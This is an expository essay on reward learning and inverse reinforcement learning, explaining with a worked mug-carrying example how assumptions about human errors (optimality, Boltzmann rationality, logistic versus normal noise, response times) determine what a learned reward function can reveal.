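# How Real Human Data Differ from the Data Reward Learning Assumes, and What the Difference Costs

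## What reward learning assumes about people, and what the data can leave undecided

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from what they do or choose. The program produces a reward function, a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number for how much somebody wants it. A second program then searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use reward learning when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write the reward function themselves, such as for a car's driving style or the tone of a chatbot's answers. When the program learns from people performing the task, researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward function to behaviour.

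People's actions don't directly show what they want, because people slip, forget, settle for good enough and see only part of the situation. A learning program therefore has to assume some rule that connects wants to choices. The rules in common use can be written in a line or two, which is too simple to describe people fully. Errors in the rule can cause the program to learn a reward function that is wrong about what the person wants.

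How much this matters depends on the purpose. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had two purposes in mind when they set out the problem in 2000: modelling how humans and animals learn, and building agents that do a task well. An engineer who only wants a robot to copy a demonstrator can accept a wrong reward function if the robot copies the demonstrator well. Skalse (2025) agrees in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but writes mainly about the other use, finding out what a person wants, for which a wrong reward function is a failure.

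### A mug, a carpet and a dishwasher

Suppose someone has to take a dirty mug from the study to the dishwasher. The short route crosses the living room and takes two steps. The first lands on a pale new carpet, and the second puts the mug in the dishwasher. The long route goes through the hall and takes three steps. There is a coat rack halfway along the hall, and it makes no difference whether the person passes it on the left or the right. The person's reward function gives 10 for loading the mug, −2 for stepping onto the carpet and 0 for every other step.

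The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. The living-room trip returns −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, and the hall trip returns 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, so the hall trip is slightly better. If the carpet penalty were less than 0.9, the living-room trip would be better.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in every situation. "Always leave the study by the hall door" is a policy, and so is "take the hall door three times in four".

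Evidence about such a person comes mostly from demonstrations and comparisons. Demonstrations are records of the person doing the task, here a log of trips with the mug. In a comparison, someone watches two recorded trips and picks the better one. Comparisons also need an assumed rule for how people choose, usually that a wrong pick is less likely the further apart the two trips' returns are.

### Three models of a demonstrator

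Skalse defines a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies, which means it takes what a person wants and returns how that person would act. The function also needs facts about the surroundings, such as where each door leads. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes and activities, states that choices reveal payoffs only relative to assumptions about the dynamics, the options open to the traveller, the information she had and the random disturbances in her choices.

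The standard models start from the value of an action. Write Q⋆(s, a) for the return a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible ever after:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · maxₓ Q⋆(s′, x) ]

R is the reward function, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount, x is any action available in s′, and E is an average over random outcomes. In the study, Q⋆ is 7 for the living-room door and 8.1 for the hall door.

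The simplest model makes the person optimal:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = maxₓ Q⋆(s, x)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. An optimal mug carrier takes the hall every single time.

Skalse calls this assumption often unrealistic, since people make mistakes and have limited information and limited powers of thought. Many algorithms therefore assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational:

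π(a | s) = exp(β · Q⋆(s, a)) / Σₓ exp(β · Q⋆(s, x))

Every action now has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. With β = 1 the mug carrier takes the hall door about 75 per cent of the time.

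Maximum causal entropy, the remaining standard model, has the same outward form but uses a different value, the soft value Qˢ:

π(a | s) = exp(β · Qˢ(s, a)) / Σₓ exp(β · Qˢ(s, x))

Qˢ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · (1/β) · log Σₓ exp(β · Qˢ(s′, x)) ]

A person who follows this policy maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably at each step. The bonus is 1/β times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The person therefore favours routes that leave many acceptable continuations open. Two equally good ways past the coat rack raise the soft value of the hall door from 8.1 to about 8.7, and under the model, the mug carrier now takes the hall 85 per cent of the time.

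It is hard to believe that anyone prefers a hall because of a pointless choice inside it. Skalse offers a better case, in which a traveller chooses between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with changes, where a missed connection would lose her more time than the faster route saves. If she knows that she makes mistakes, she may well take the direct train, even if a flawless traveller would not. So the model captures something about people, but it also predicts the implausible preference for the hall with the coat rack.

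### Making data and reading data

Researchers use behavioural models in two directions. Run forwards, a model generates synthetic data. For example, a researcher writes down the mug carrier's reward function, calculates the 75 per cent chance of taking the hall, and has a computer simulate a thousand trips at those odds, about 750 by the hall and 250 across the carpet. Such data take almost no time or money to produce, and because the researcher already knows the reward function, they can check whether a learning algorithm recovers the −2 from the trips.

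The same model can be used in reverse to infer a reward function from trips. Suppose a real person makes the thousand trips and takes the hall 750 times, and the learner already has the correct reward of 10 for the dishwasher. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, odds of three to one imply a gap in value of log 3, or about 1.1, so the learner infers a reward of −2 for the carpet. If the learner assumes the person is optimal, the carpet's reward must be exactly −0.9, because an optimal person uses both doors only if they are equally good. Under maximum causal entropy, also with β = 1, the coat rack accounts for part of the preference for the hall, and the inferred reward for the carpet is about −1.4.

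For a reward function that adds up weighted features, such as "steps on carpet", *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the rule that maximum-entropy algorithms use to fit the weights. The algorithm compares how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often it occurs under the model, and adjusts the weights until the two match. Here it adjusts the carpet's weight until the model crosses the carpet on a quarter of its trips, as in the demonstrations.

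The procedure also runs to completion when its model of behaviour is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the implied reward function is then still well defined but need not be the agent's own. In the mug example, all three penalties for the carpet fit the log perfectly, but at least two of them are wrong.

### When several reward functions fit the same data

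In those calculations, the dishwasher's reward of 10 was known. If it isn't, the data may not determine a person's rewards, even with a correct model. A second Boltzmann-rational person might assign a reward of 20 to the dishwasher and −2.9 to the carpet. Her returns would be 15.1 through the living room and 16.2 through the hall. The gap is again 1.1, so she would also take the hall 75 per cent of the time, and no number of trips could distinguish her from the first person.

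*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes in general terms what data can leave undecided about a reward function. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The data can lead a learner to the right class but cannot show which reward function in that class is the true one. The extent of these classes is the source's ambiguity, which remains even after infinitely many observations because f(R) already includes the exact probability of every choice.

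Much of that ambiguity has a simple structure, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Give each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for every step from s to s′ the amount

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the living room has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has a potential of 0. With a discount of 0.9, entering the living room adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. If the person leaves one step later, the discount shrinks that 10 to 9 as seen from the moment of entry, and the two cancel exactly. Each extra step spent in the room changes the reward by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted total is still zero no matter when the person leaves. Someone who starts in the living room loses 10 whatever she does next, so the ranking of her options is again unchanged.

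For the mug carrier, stepping onto the carpet now earns −2 + 9 = 7, and loading the mug from the living room earns 10 − 10 = 0. Someone who read these rewards one by one would conclude that the person likes stepping on the carpet. Yet the short trip still returns 7 and the long one 8.1, and the behaviour is the same under all three models.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies determine the reward function up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's chance outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Economists had a similar result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that, in the models of sequential choice that economists estimate, choices determine the reward up to essentially a potential attached to each state.

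Under this theorem, the two noisy models in the carpet example have exactly the same ambiguity, but from the same thousand trips one gives carpet a reward of −2 and the other −1.4. Ambiguity measures how much a model leaves undecided, not whether the rest is true.

Optimal demonstrations leave more undecided. According to Skalse and colleagues, they determine the reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions best. If the mug carrier always takes the hall, an observer who assumes optimality and still takes the 10 as given learns that the carpet's penalty is more than 0.9, but not whether it is 1 or 1,000.

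A large class can still be harmless. Let g be whatever somebody wants to compute from the learned reward function, for instance the best policy for a robot. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

that is, if all the reward functions in a class lead to the same decision. The person with 10 and −2 and the person with 20 and −2.9 both want the robot to go by the hall, so in this house it makes no difference which of the two functions it learns. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the sources they study pass this test when the aim is an optimal policy in the environment where the data arose. The main exception is comparisons without any noise.

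The tolerance depends on the house. If the hall is one step longer, a reward of 10 for the dishwasher gives a return of about 7.3 through the hall and 7 through the living room, so the hall is still the better route. With a reward of 20, the returns are about 14.6 through the hall and 15.1 through the living room, so the robot should walk over the carpet. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result: wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give those actions any expected reward. The proof needs reward functions that can depend on where a step ends, a wider family than some researchers use.

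### Low ambiguity at the price of plausibility

All of these theorems rely on the data coming from the assumed model. In the March 2022 version of their paper, Skalse and colleagues noted that data from people differ observably from data synthesised under the standard assumptions. They also noted that there may be a trade-off between ambiguity and plausibility (how closely a behavioural model matches the way people choose), since a data source can have low ambiguity because its assumptions are less realistic.

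Their limiting case is a person who states the reward function directly. In the terms above, f(R) = R. Each class contains a single function and ambiguity is zero, so no other source can do better on that measure. In the mug example, the carrier says "10, −2, otherwise 0" and the learner records it. This source is so informative because it assumes people can give correct numbers for every step of everything they care about. If they could, reward learning would be unnecessary.

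A less extreme case is their theorem that noisy comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every step that can occur, leaving no ambiguity from potential shaping. The result relies on very flexible comparisons, including ones between a single step and an empty fragment. Someone would have to judge repeatedly and reliably whether one step onto a carpet is better than nothing happening.

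Skalse and colleagues worded the limitation differently in the version they published in 2023. They write that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, that learning algorithms are therefore often misspecified in practice, and that the formal study of this is future work. They cite a study by Orsini and co-authors here. Skalse cites the same study in his thesis for the observable differences between human and synthesised data.

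Less realistic assumptions about people may let the data determine the reward more precisely, but this trade-off doesn't always hold. Of two standard models, optimality seems less realistic than Boltzmann-rationality, yet it leaves more about the reward undecided.

Econometrics has an older and more careful version of this idea, which the economist Charles Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, illustrates it with missing data. Suppose 80 per cent of the people in a survey answer a question, and 60 per cent of those say yes. Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the share of the whole population that would say yes lies somewhere between 48 and 68 per cent. A larger survey does not narrow that range, because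 it also includes more people who do not answer. If we assume that they resemble those who do, the answer is exactly 60 per cent. The extra precision comes entirely from that assumption, which Manski thinks is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Manski (2011) had already observed, in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, that sufficiently strong assumptions can produce complete certainty, and the assumption that a person recites her reward function is of this kind.

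Manski's law is most secure when one assumption contains another, because adding a claim can never make the whole more likely to be true. Optimality and Boltzmann-rationality are rivals, and neither contains the other, so the pair can run against the trade-off without contradicting the law. A nested pair follows the trade-off. If 750 of 1,000 hall trips use the same door, the modest assumption that people take the better door more often implies only that the carpet's cost is more than 0.9. The stronger assumption that people follow the Boltzmann rule with β fixed at 1 implies that the cost is 2.

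Economists who use partial identification begin with the data alone, then add assumptions and report how each one changes the range of possible answers. Molinari notes in her survey of the field, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), that this process may produce a single answer, but that is not its goal. Skalse and colleagues follow Manski in describing what each data source leaves open, rather than adding constraints until only one reward function is left.

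A learned reward function usually goes to another program, which needs a single function to maximise, so the algorithm has to choose one from the class that the data allow. Manski recalls his fellow econometrician Jerry Hausman telling him of a similar demand at a conference in 1988: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the various algorithms as different principles for choosing within a class. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, an extra condition that exactly one member of the class satisfies. Someone who sees only the chosen function cannot tell which of its values were set by the person's choices and which by the normalisation.

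## How an assumed pattern of mistakes turns choices into measurements of value

A learner that works from comparisons needs an assumption about mistakes as well as the choices themselves. Suppose a rater, meaning a person who compares pieces of behaviour or text, judges the same two mug trips many times and sometimes picks the worse one. If mistakes are rarer when the trips are further apart in value, the learner can infer the size of the gap from how often she errs.

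The usual assumption is the Boltzmann rule, applied to two options. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of trips A and B, the rater prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(β · G(A)) / ( exp(β · G(A)) + exp(β · G(B)) )

Statisticians know this formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and it underlies the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons. (It also takes for granted that people judge a recording by its return, which they may not.) To infer values, the learner solves the formula for the gap:

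G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the share of comparisons that A wins, and log(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds. If a rater prefers A 73.1 per cent of the time, the odds are about 2.72 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.72 is about 1, so with β = 1 the gap in value is about 1. A rate of 88.1 per cent gives a gap of about 2, and 95.3 per cent gives a gap of about 3. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a learner with unlimited data recovers the true differences in reward if people follow this rule.

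### Why a rater's mistakes make her more informative

A rater who never makes a mistake is a problem for this method. She picks the better trip every time, whether the gap in value is tiny or huge, so her choices show the order of the trips (ordinal information) but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them (cardinal information).

An errorless rater who compares every fragment of the two mug trips, including single steps and an empty fragment, would give the same answers for any carpet reward between −0.9 and −9. If stepping onto the carpet is worth −2, the whole living-room trip returns 7, and if the step is worth −8, the trip returns 1. Both totals fall between the 0 for doing nothing and the hall trip's 8.1. A Boltzmann rater with β = 1, choosing between the carpet step and nothing, picks the step 12 per cent of the time if it is worth −2 and 0.03 per cent if it is worth −8, so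 with enough answers a learner can tell the two values apart.

Skalse and colleagues prove general versions of both halves of this example. In their theorem, noisy comparisons determine every step's reward when a Boltzmann rater compares arbitrary fragments. If she compares only whole trips from the start, her choices cannot reveal whether the reward includes potential shaping that gives every starting situation the same potential. Such shaping shifts the return of every whole trip by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the learner subtracts one return from another. Her choices also don't determine the rewards of steps that no trip can reach.

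The reward is more ambiguous when the rater makes no errors. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes an errorless rater's answers about fragments. In some environments, the answers also stay the same under any other change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero. In those environments, the learner can learn which steps are better than others and which are better than nothing, but not by how much.

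A robot that knows exactly where each action leads needs only a ranking of whole trips, since it just has to find the best one. When outcomes are uncertain, it also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose someone ranks the dishwasher above the kitchen counter and the counter above the study as places for a mug. The robot can leave the mug on the counter for certain, or head for the dishwasher with a battery that half the time dies before it gets out of the study. The better choice depends on whether the counter is closer in value to the dishwasher or to the study, which the ranking doesn't show.

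A person who makes no mistakes can reveal how far apart outcomes are in value by choosing between gambles. The learner offers her either the counter for certain or a gamble that gives the dishwasher with probability q and the study otherwise, and varies q until she has no preference. If that happens at q = 0.9, the counter's value lies nine-tenths of the way from the study's to the dishwasher's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of utility on choices of this kind in the 1940s. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a person always picks the gamble with the higher average return, her choices leave the same ambiguity about the reward as Boltzmann comparisons of whole trips, and also leave its positive scale factor undetermined.

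So we can measure how much someone wants a thing by the risk she would take for it when choosing between gambles, or by her error rate in Boltzmann comparisons. Using her error rate works only if her errors follow the Boltzmann formula. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons "rely heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise".

### Where the unit comes from

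The results for Boltzmann comparisons have no scale factor because the learner knows β in advance. In the formula, β only multiplies the gap in reward. A preference rate of 73.1 per cent means a gap of 1 if β is 1, a gap of 0.5 if β is 2 and a gap of 10 if β is 0.1, and no number of comparisons can distinguish these cases. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one by adding three assumptions: the difference in quality that a rater perceives follows a logistic distribution, the mean of that distribution is the difference in reward, and its scale is 1, which sets the unit of reward.

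An arbitrary unit is often harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The unit matters when an engineer combines the learned reward with something that has its own unit. Suppose the mug carrier's preference for the hall implies a reward gap of 1.1 with β = 1, and the engineer subtracts 0.8 for the extra electricity a robot uses on the longer route. The robot should then take the hall, but with β = 2 the gap is only 0.55 and the robot should cross the carpet. Researchers can try to estimate β, but they need information about the gaps from a source other than the same comparisons.

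### A rater who errs one time in five

How often a rater errs may not depend at all on how much the options differ in value. Suppose a mug can end up in the dishwasher, on the counter or still in the study. One rater values these outcomes at 10, 1 and 0, because a dirty mug on the counter annoys her almost as much as one in the study. Another values them at 10, 9 and 0. Both pick the worse outcome in 20 per cent of comparisons, however far apart the two values are, perhaps because their attention lapses. Economists have a family of "trembling-hand" models for errors of this kind.

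The two raters produce identical data: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 80 per cent of the time. A learner now fits the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to equal numbers of each comparison. The best fit is the one where each outcome's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. B wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the learner puts it halfway between A and C. A wins 80 per cent of its comparisons, so the gap d between neighbouring outcomes has to satisfy

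1/(1 + exp(−d)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2d)) = 0.8 + 0.8

which gives d ≈ 0.97. The fitted values are 1.94, 0.97 and 0.

With these values, the robot with the bad battery faces a tie, because the counter and an even chance of the dishwasher or the study are both worth 0.97. Both raters value the gamble at 5, but the first values the counter at 1 and would want the robot to take the gamble, while the second values the counter at 9 and would want the mug there. Collecting more comparisons would only make the learner more confident that the two options are equal.

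Checking the fit could reveal a problem. In the data, A is chosen over B, B over C, and A over C, each 80 per cent of the time. The fitted values predict 72.5 per cent for the first two pairs and 87.4 per cent for the third. With about 75 comparisons of each pair, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would reject the Boltzmann rule roughly four times in five. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses an equivalent check, based on the rule's requirement that log-odds add up. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time and B beats C at the same rate, A should beat C 94 per cent of the time.

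Both checks need the comparison between A and C. If the data contain only A against B and B against C, the Boltzmann rule fits perfectly with two gaps of 1.39, which still puts B halfway between A and C. A dataset that covers each pair only once has no frequencies to check for individual pairs.

A different fitting method doesn't help either. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a method that, when the Bradley-Terry model is false, returns the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. For our raters, those scores are evenly spaced, 0.92 apart. Such scores are well defined, but they can favour the wrong answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* constructs preferences over four answers in which b beats d 98 per cent of the time, d beats c 94 per cent of the time and c beats b 64 per cent of the time, a cycle that no Boltzmann rater could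 produce. When a or b is compared with c or d, the log-odds on balance favour a and b, but the best Boltzmann fit gives c and d the higher average reward.

### Logistic or normal errors

Even if a rater's mistakes get rarer as the gap grows, they may follow a different curve from the logistic one that the Boltzmann rule implies. In an older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, errors follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

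Suppose a rater prefers X to Y 73.1 per cent of the time and Y to Z 99.9 per cent of the time. The difference in value between Y and Z is then 6.9 times the difference between X and Y if we assume a logistic curve, but 5.0 times if we assume a normal curve. The two curves nearly agree for moderate preferences (if the rater preferred Y to Z 90 per cent of the time, the ratios would be 2.2 and 2.1) but disagree for strong ones. This disagreement can change a robot's choice between getting Y for certain and taking a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of X and a 15 per cent chance of Z. Y has the higher expected value under the logistic curve, but the gamble does under the normal curve.

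More data on the same two pairs cannot show which curve is right, because each curve fits both rates exactly. The learner could also ask about X against Z, but the logistic curve predicts one mistake in about 2,700 comparisons and the normal curve one in about 9,500, so it would take tens of thousands of answers to that one question to tell the curves apart.

In practice, most researchers use the logistic curve without examining the choice. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that direct preference optimisation, a common method for training chatbots on comparisons, assumes a known logistic curve, and *Sign-SZPO* (2025) argues that most recent work has overlooked this assumption. Both papers develop methods that do not assume a particular curve. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s.

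### The case for the Boltzmann rule

Random utility theory derives the Boltzmann rule from a simple model of choice. On each occasion, an option seems to be worth its true value plus a random error, and the person picks the option that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve used to model the largest of many random quantities, the difference between two errors is logistic and the rule follows exactly. The errors can stand for misperception, passing moods or, in a group, differences between people. But nobody can observe them, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani remark in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that researchers often choose such assumptions only for analytical convenience.

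The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. The axiom implies that each option has a positive weight and that people choose options in proportion to their weights. Writing each weight as exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann rule. The axiom also implies that log-odds add up across pairs, a condition that the raters with the 20 per cent error rate violate.

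Luce's axiom makes implausible predictions when a menu contains near-duplicates. Suppose someone chooses the hall trip over the living-room trip with odds of 3 to 1. A new menu lists the hall trip twice, once passing the coat rack on the left and once on the right. According to the axiom, each version keeps its odds of 3 to 1 against the living room, so the hall's total share rises from 75 to 86 per cent. Maximum causal entropy made much the same prediction about the coat rack.

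One argument for the Boltzmann rule comes from information theory and doesn't rely on psychology. Suppose an analyst knows how much value a person gets from her choices on average, and nothing else about how she chooses. Of all the choice rules with that average, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, so it spreads the choices as evenly as the average allows. An analyst who uses it therefore assumes no patterns without evidence. This is a sensible way to guess, but it gives us no reason to think that people's mistakes follow the rule.

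The general shape of the rule has the best empirical support. People give more correct answers as the difference between two stimuli grows, which *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. The classic experiments asked people which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Dashiell found the same pattern for favourite colours in 1937, and Mosteller and Nogee found it for bets in 1951. These results are evidence against a fixed 20 per cent error rate at every gap as a full description of any rater. They don't show that the curve is logistic, because a normal curve and many others also rise with the gap.

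### What experiments on human choice show against it

The rule's more specific predictions are less accurate. If a person prefers A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, the rule implies that she prefers A to C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is a lenient test. The raters with the constant error pass it because all their rates are equal.

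People sometimes fail even weaker versions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work from 1969, 2006 and 2016 on violations of stochastic transitivity. In the earliest, by Amos Tversky, people chose repeatedly between gambles that offered either a slightly bigger prize or a slightly better chance of winning. Some chose the bigger prize when the chances looked alike and the better chance when the difference was obvious, so their choices formed a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the same explanation, that different attributes dominate different comparisons. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, because it gives each option a single number.

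Some engineers now use language models in place of human raters, but the models' choices have a similar problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested several models' choices for strong stochastic transitivity and found significant violations in every combination of model and dataset. This is a reason to be cautious about using models as raters, though it isn't evidence about people.

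Error rates can also depend on things other than the gap in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention pairs in which one option is obviously better in every respect. Someone offered £10 or £10.01 will almost never take the smaller sum, although the difference means nothing to her. If she picks the larger sum 99 per cent of the time, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives a value gap of 4.6. The same rule gives a gap of 1 when she picks one option over another 73.1 per cent of the time, so a learner using it would rate her preference for the extra penny as more than four times as strong.

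Assumptions about errors have changed scientific conclusions too. Expected utility theory holds that people value a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes, and economists have long argued about whether this is true. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Buschena and Zilberman analysed the same choices twice. When they assumed that errors had the same spread for every pair of gambles, rival theories explained the data better than expected utility theory. When they let the spread vary between pairs, no rival did.

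### What choice frequencies prove on their own

Without assumptions about the shape of the errors, choice frequencies don't reveal a person's preference between any two options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2021) show this for a class of models in which errors can have any shape and differ from pair to pair, as long as they average out to zero and meet a technical condition. They present this as a result that specialists already knew but rarely state.

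The frequency of a choice shows how often one option seems better, but the true preference in these models is the average of how much better it seems, so the two can disagree. In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. Her taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next. When she is cautious, the ticket seems worse than the sure payment by at most 0.83. When she is bold, it seems better by up to 2.31. She takes the ticket only 40 per cent of the time, yet on average it seems better by 0.05. An analyst who assumes symmetric errors would conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

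Reward learning can't easily do without strengths of feeling, because it uses them whenever it weighs uncertain outcomes. This weakens the objection that the average is an odd definition of what she prefers, since it adds up strengths of feeling across different moods, and that the option she takes more often is as good a definition.

Stronger assumptions about errors allow stronger conclusions. If errors are symmetric, the option a person picks more often is the one she prefers. If they also have the same shape and spread for every pair, a learner can rank two options she has never compared by checking which she picks more often over a third. To get the relative sizes of the gaps in value from a handful of options, the learner needs a complete formula, such as the logistic curve. To get the unit of value, it also needs β. Each assumption includes the previous one, so the sequence follows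 Manski's law exactly.

For the two raters with the 20 per cent error rate, a learner should have stopped at assuming symmetry. It would then have ranked A above B and B above C, which is correct for both raters, and drawn no conclusion about the gamble. If it had also assumed the same shape for every pair, it would have reached a contradiction. A and B do equally well against C, which implies that they are equally good, but A beats B 80 per cent of the time.

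### What response times add

People take longer to choose when the options are close. Psychologists have found this even when people judge which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to recover some of what choice frequencies alone don't determine. They assume that a person chooses faster when the difference between the options seems larger on a given occasion, but they don't need to know how much faster.

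Their main theorem uses the time someone takes to choose to test whether she prefers x to y. She does, whatever shape her errors have, if for every possible time limit, x makes up at least half of the choices she makes within that limit. The test works because y could be the better option despite being chosen less often only if it seemed much better when she did choose it. She would then have chosen it quickly, so y would have made up more than half of her choices within some short limit.

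In the ticket example, the test is inconclusive. About half of the person's choices of the ticket would be faster than any of her choices of the sure payment, so the ticket leads at first and the sure payment overtakes it later. The test does avoid the mistake the analyst made by assuming symmetry.

With symmetric errors, response times also show which of two gaps in value is larger. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani restate the result as follows. If a person chooses x over y with frequency p, the learner finds the response time below which a share 1/(2p) of the choices of x fall. For p = 0.8, that share is 62.5 per cent. These faster choices of x make up half of all choices between x and y, so the time corresponds to the median of the differences that the person felt. With symmetric errors, that median equals the true gap, so a shorter time means a larger gap, but a shorter average response time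 would not reliably show this.

This is the information that the robot with the bad battery lacked. The gamble between the dishwasher and the study is better than the counter exactly when the gap from A to B is larger than the gap from B to C. The first rater would choose A over B quickly and B over C slowly, and the second would do the reverse, so their response times would differ even though their choices were identical. The method works if the raters' errors come from fluctuations in their sense of the gap, but if the errors come from pressing the wrong button, the speed of a wrong answer has little to do with value.

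Some machine-learning researchers go further and estimate the gap in value between two options from response times, which requires a full model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the gap, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the thresholds at +½ and −½. Choices then follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and the average end point divided by the average time equals the gap. When the gap grows from 6.9 to 10, the better option's share rises only from 99.9 to 99.995 per cent, which is very hard to detect, but the average time falls by about 30 per cent. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add information when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning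 with Response Time* (2025) reports that a learner using both choices and response times clearly outperforms learners using only choices on image-preference benchmarks.

These methods replace an assumption about errors with one about response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that the relation between response time and strength of preference is complex, and a rater who reads two long answers will be slow even when her preference is clear. In *Time is knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2026) work out in general what response times can reveal about hidden quantities such as willingness to pay or happiness.

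The most direct test on human choices comes from an article by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, accepted in 2023. They took two existing datasets in which people chose repeatedly between gambles, and predicted the choices for pairs of gambles they had held back. The response-time method with symmetric errors predicted 76 per cent of these choices correctly in one dataset and 72 per cent in the other. Standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a logistic or similar curve for errors, got at most 60 and 59 per cent, where guessing at random would get about 50. Part of that shortfall may come from the utility formulas rather than the assumed errors. To predict how often people would choose each option, they also had to assume that the distribution of errors has the same shape for every pair, and with that assumption the response-time method lost its advantage.

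## Demonstrations by trained agents and demonstrations by people

Learners that work from demonstrations also infer how much a person values an outcome from how often she makes mistakes. If a person carrying a mug drops it on one trip in a hundred, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers that her reward is about 4.6 lower when she drops the mug than when she doesn't. But she may hate breaking mugs much more than that and drop them because her hands are wet.

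### What each model of the demonstrator leaves open

As with comparisons, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann rule can work out the gap in value between two actions from how often the person takes each. The learner can't tell from these gaps how good the situation itself is, so one number per situation is left undetermined. That number is the potential in potential shaping. The same is true of maximum causal entropy.

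An optimal person's actions don't reveal the gaps. Skalse and colleagues describe the reward functions that fit her behaviour as follows. Choose any number Ψ(s) for each situation, to serve as the value of being there. A reward function R₂ fits if every action satisfies

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ · Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and for no others.

Suppose there are ten situations, each with three actions, one of which is best. The learner then has 30 average rewards to find. Under either of the noisy models, determining the ten free numbers gives it all 30. Under optimality, determining them gives it only the rewards for the ten best actions and an upper limit on each of the other 20.

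The theorem about optimal policies also requires the person to take every best action at least sometimes. If the mug carrier always passes the coat rack on the left, an observer can't tell whether passing it on the right is just as good or much worse.

A learner usually sees trips rather than the policy itself, and this matters more when the demonstrator is optimal. A Boltzmann-rational carrier has some chance of going anywhere she can go, so a long enough log shows her policy in every situation she can reach. Only the rewards of steps she cannot reach remain undetermined. An optimal carrier never enters the living room, so her log doesn't show what she would do there. The learner could suppose that she gets a reward of 1,000 for putting the mug on the sofa, provided it also supposes a penalty of more than 892 for stepping onto the carpet. The trip to the sofa is then worth less than the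 8.1 she gets by going through the hall. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards in unvisited situations can take any values, as long as any reward large enough to attract her is offset in this way.

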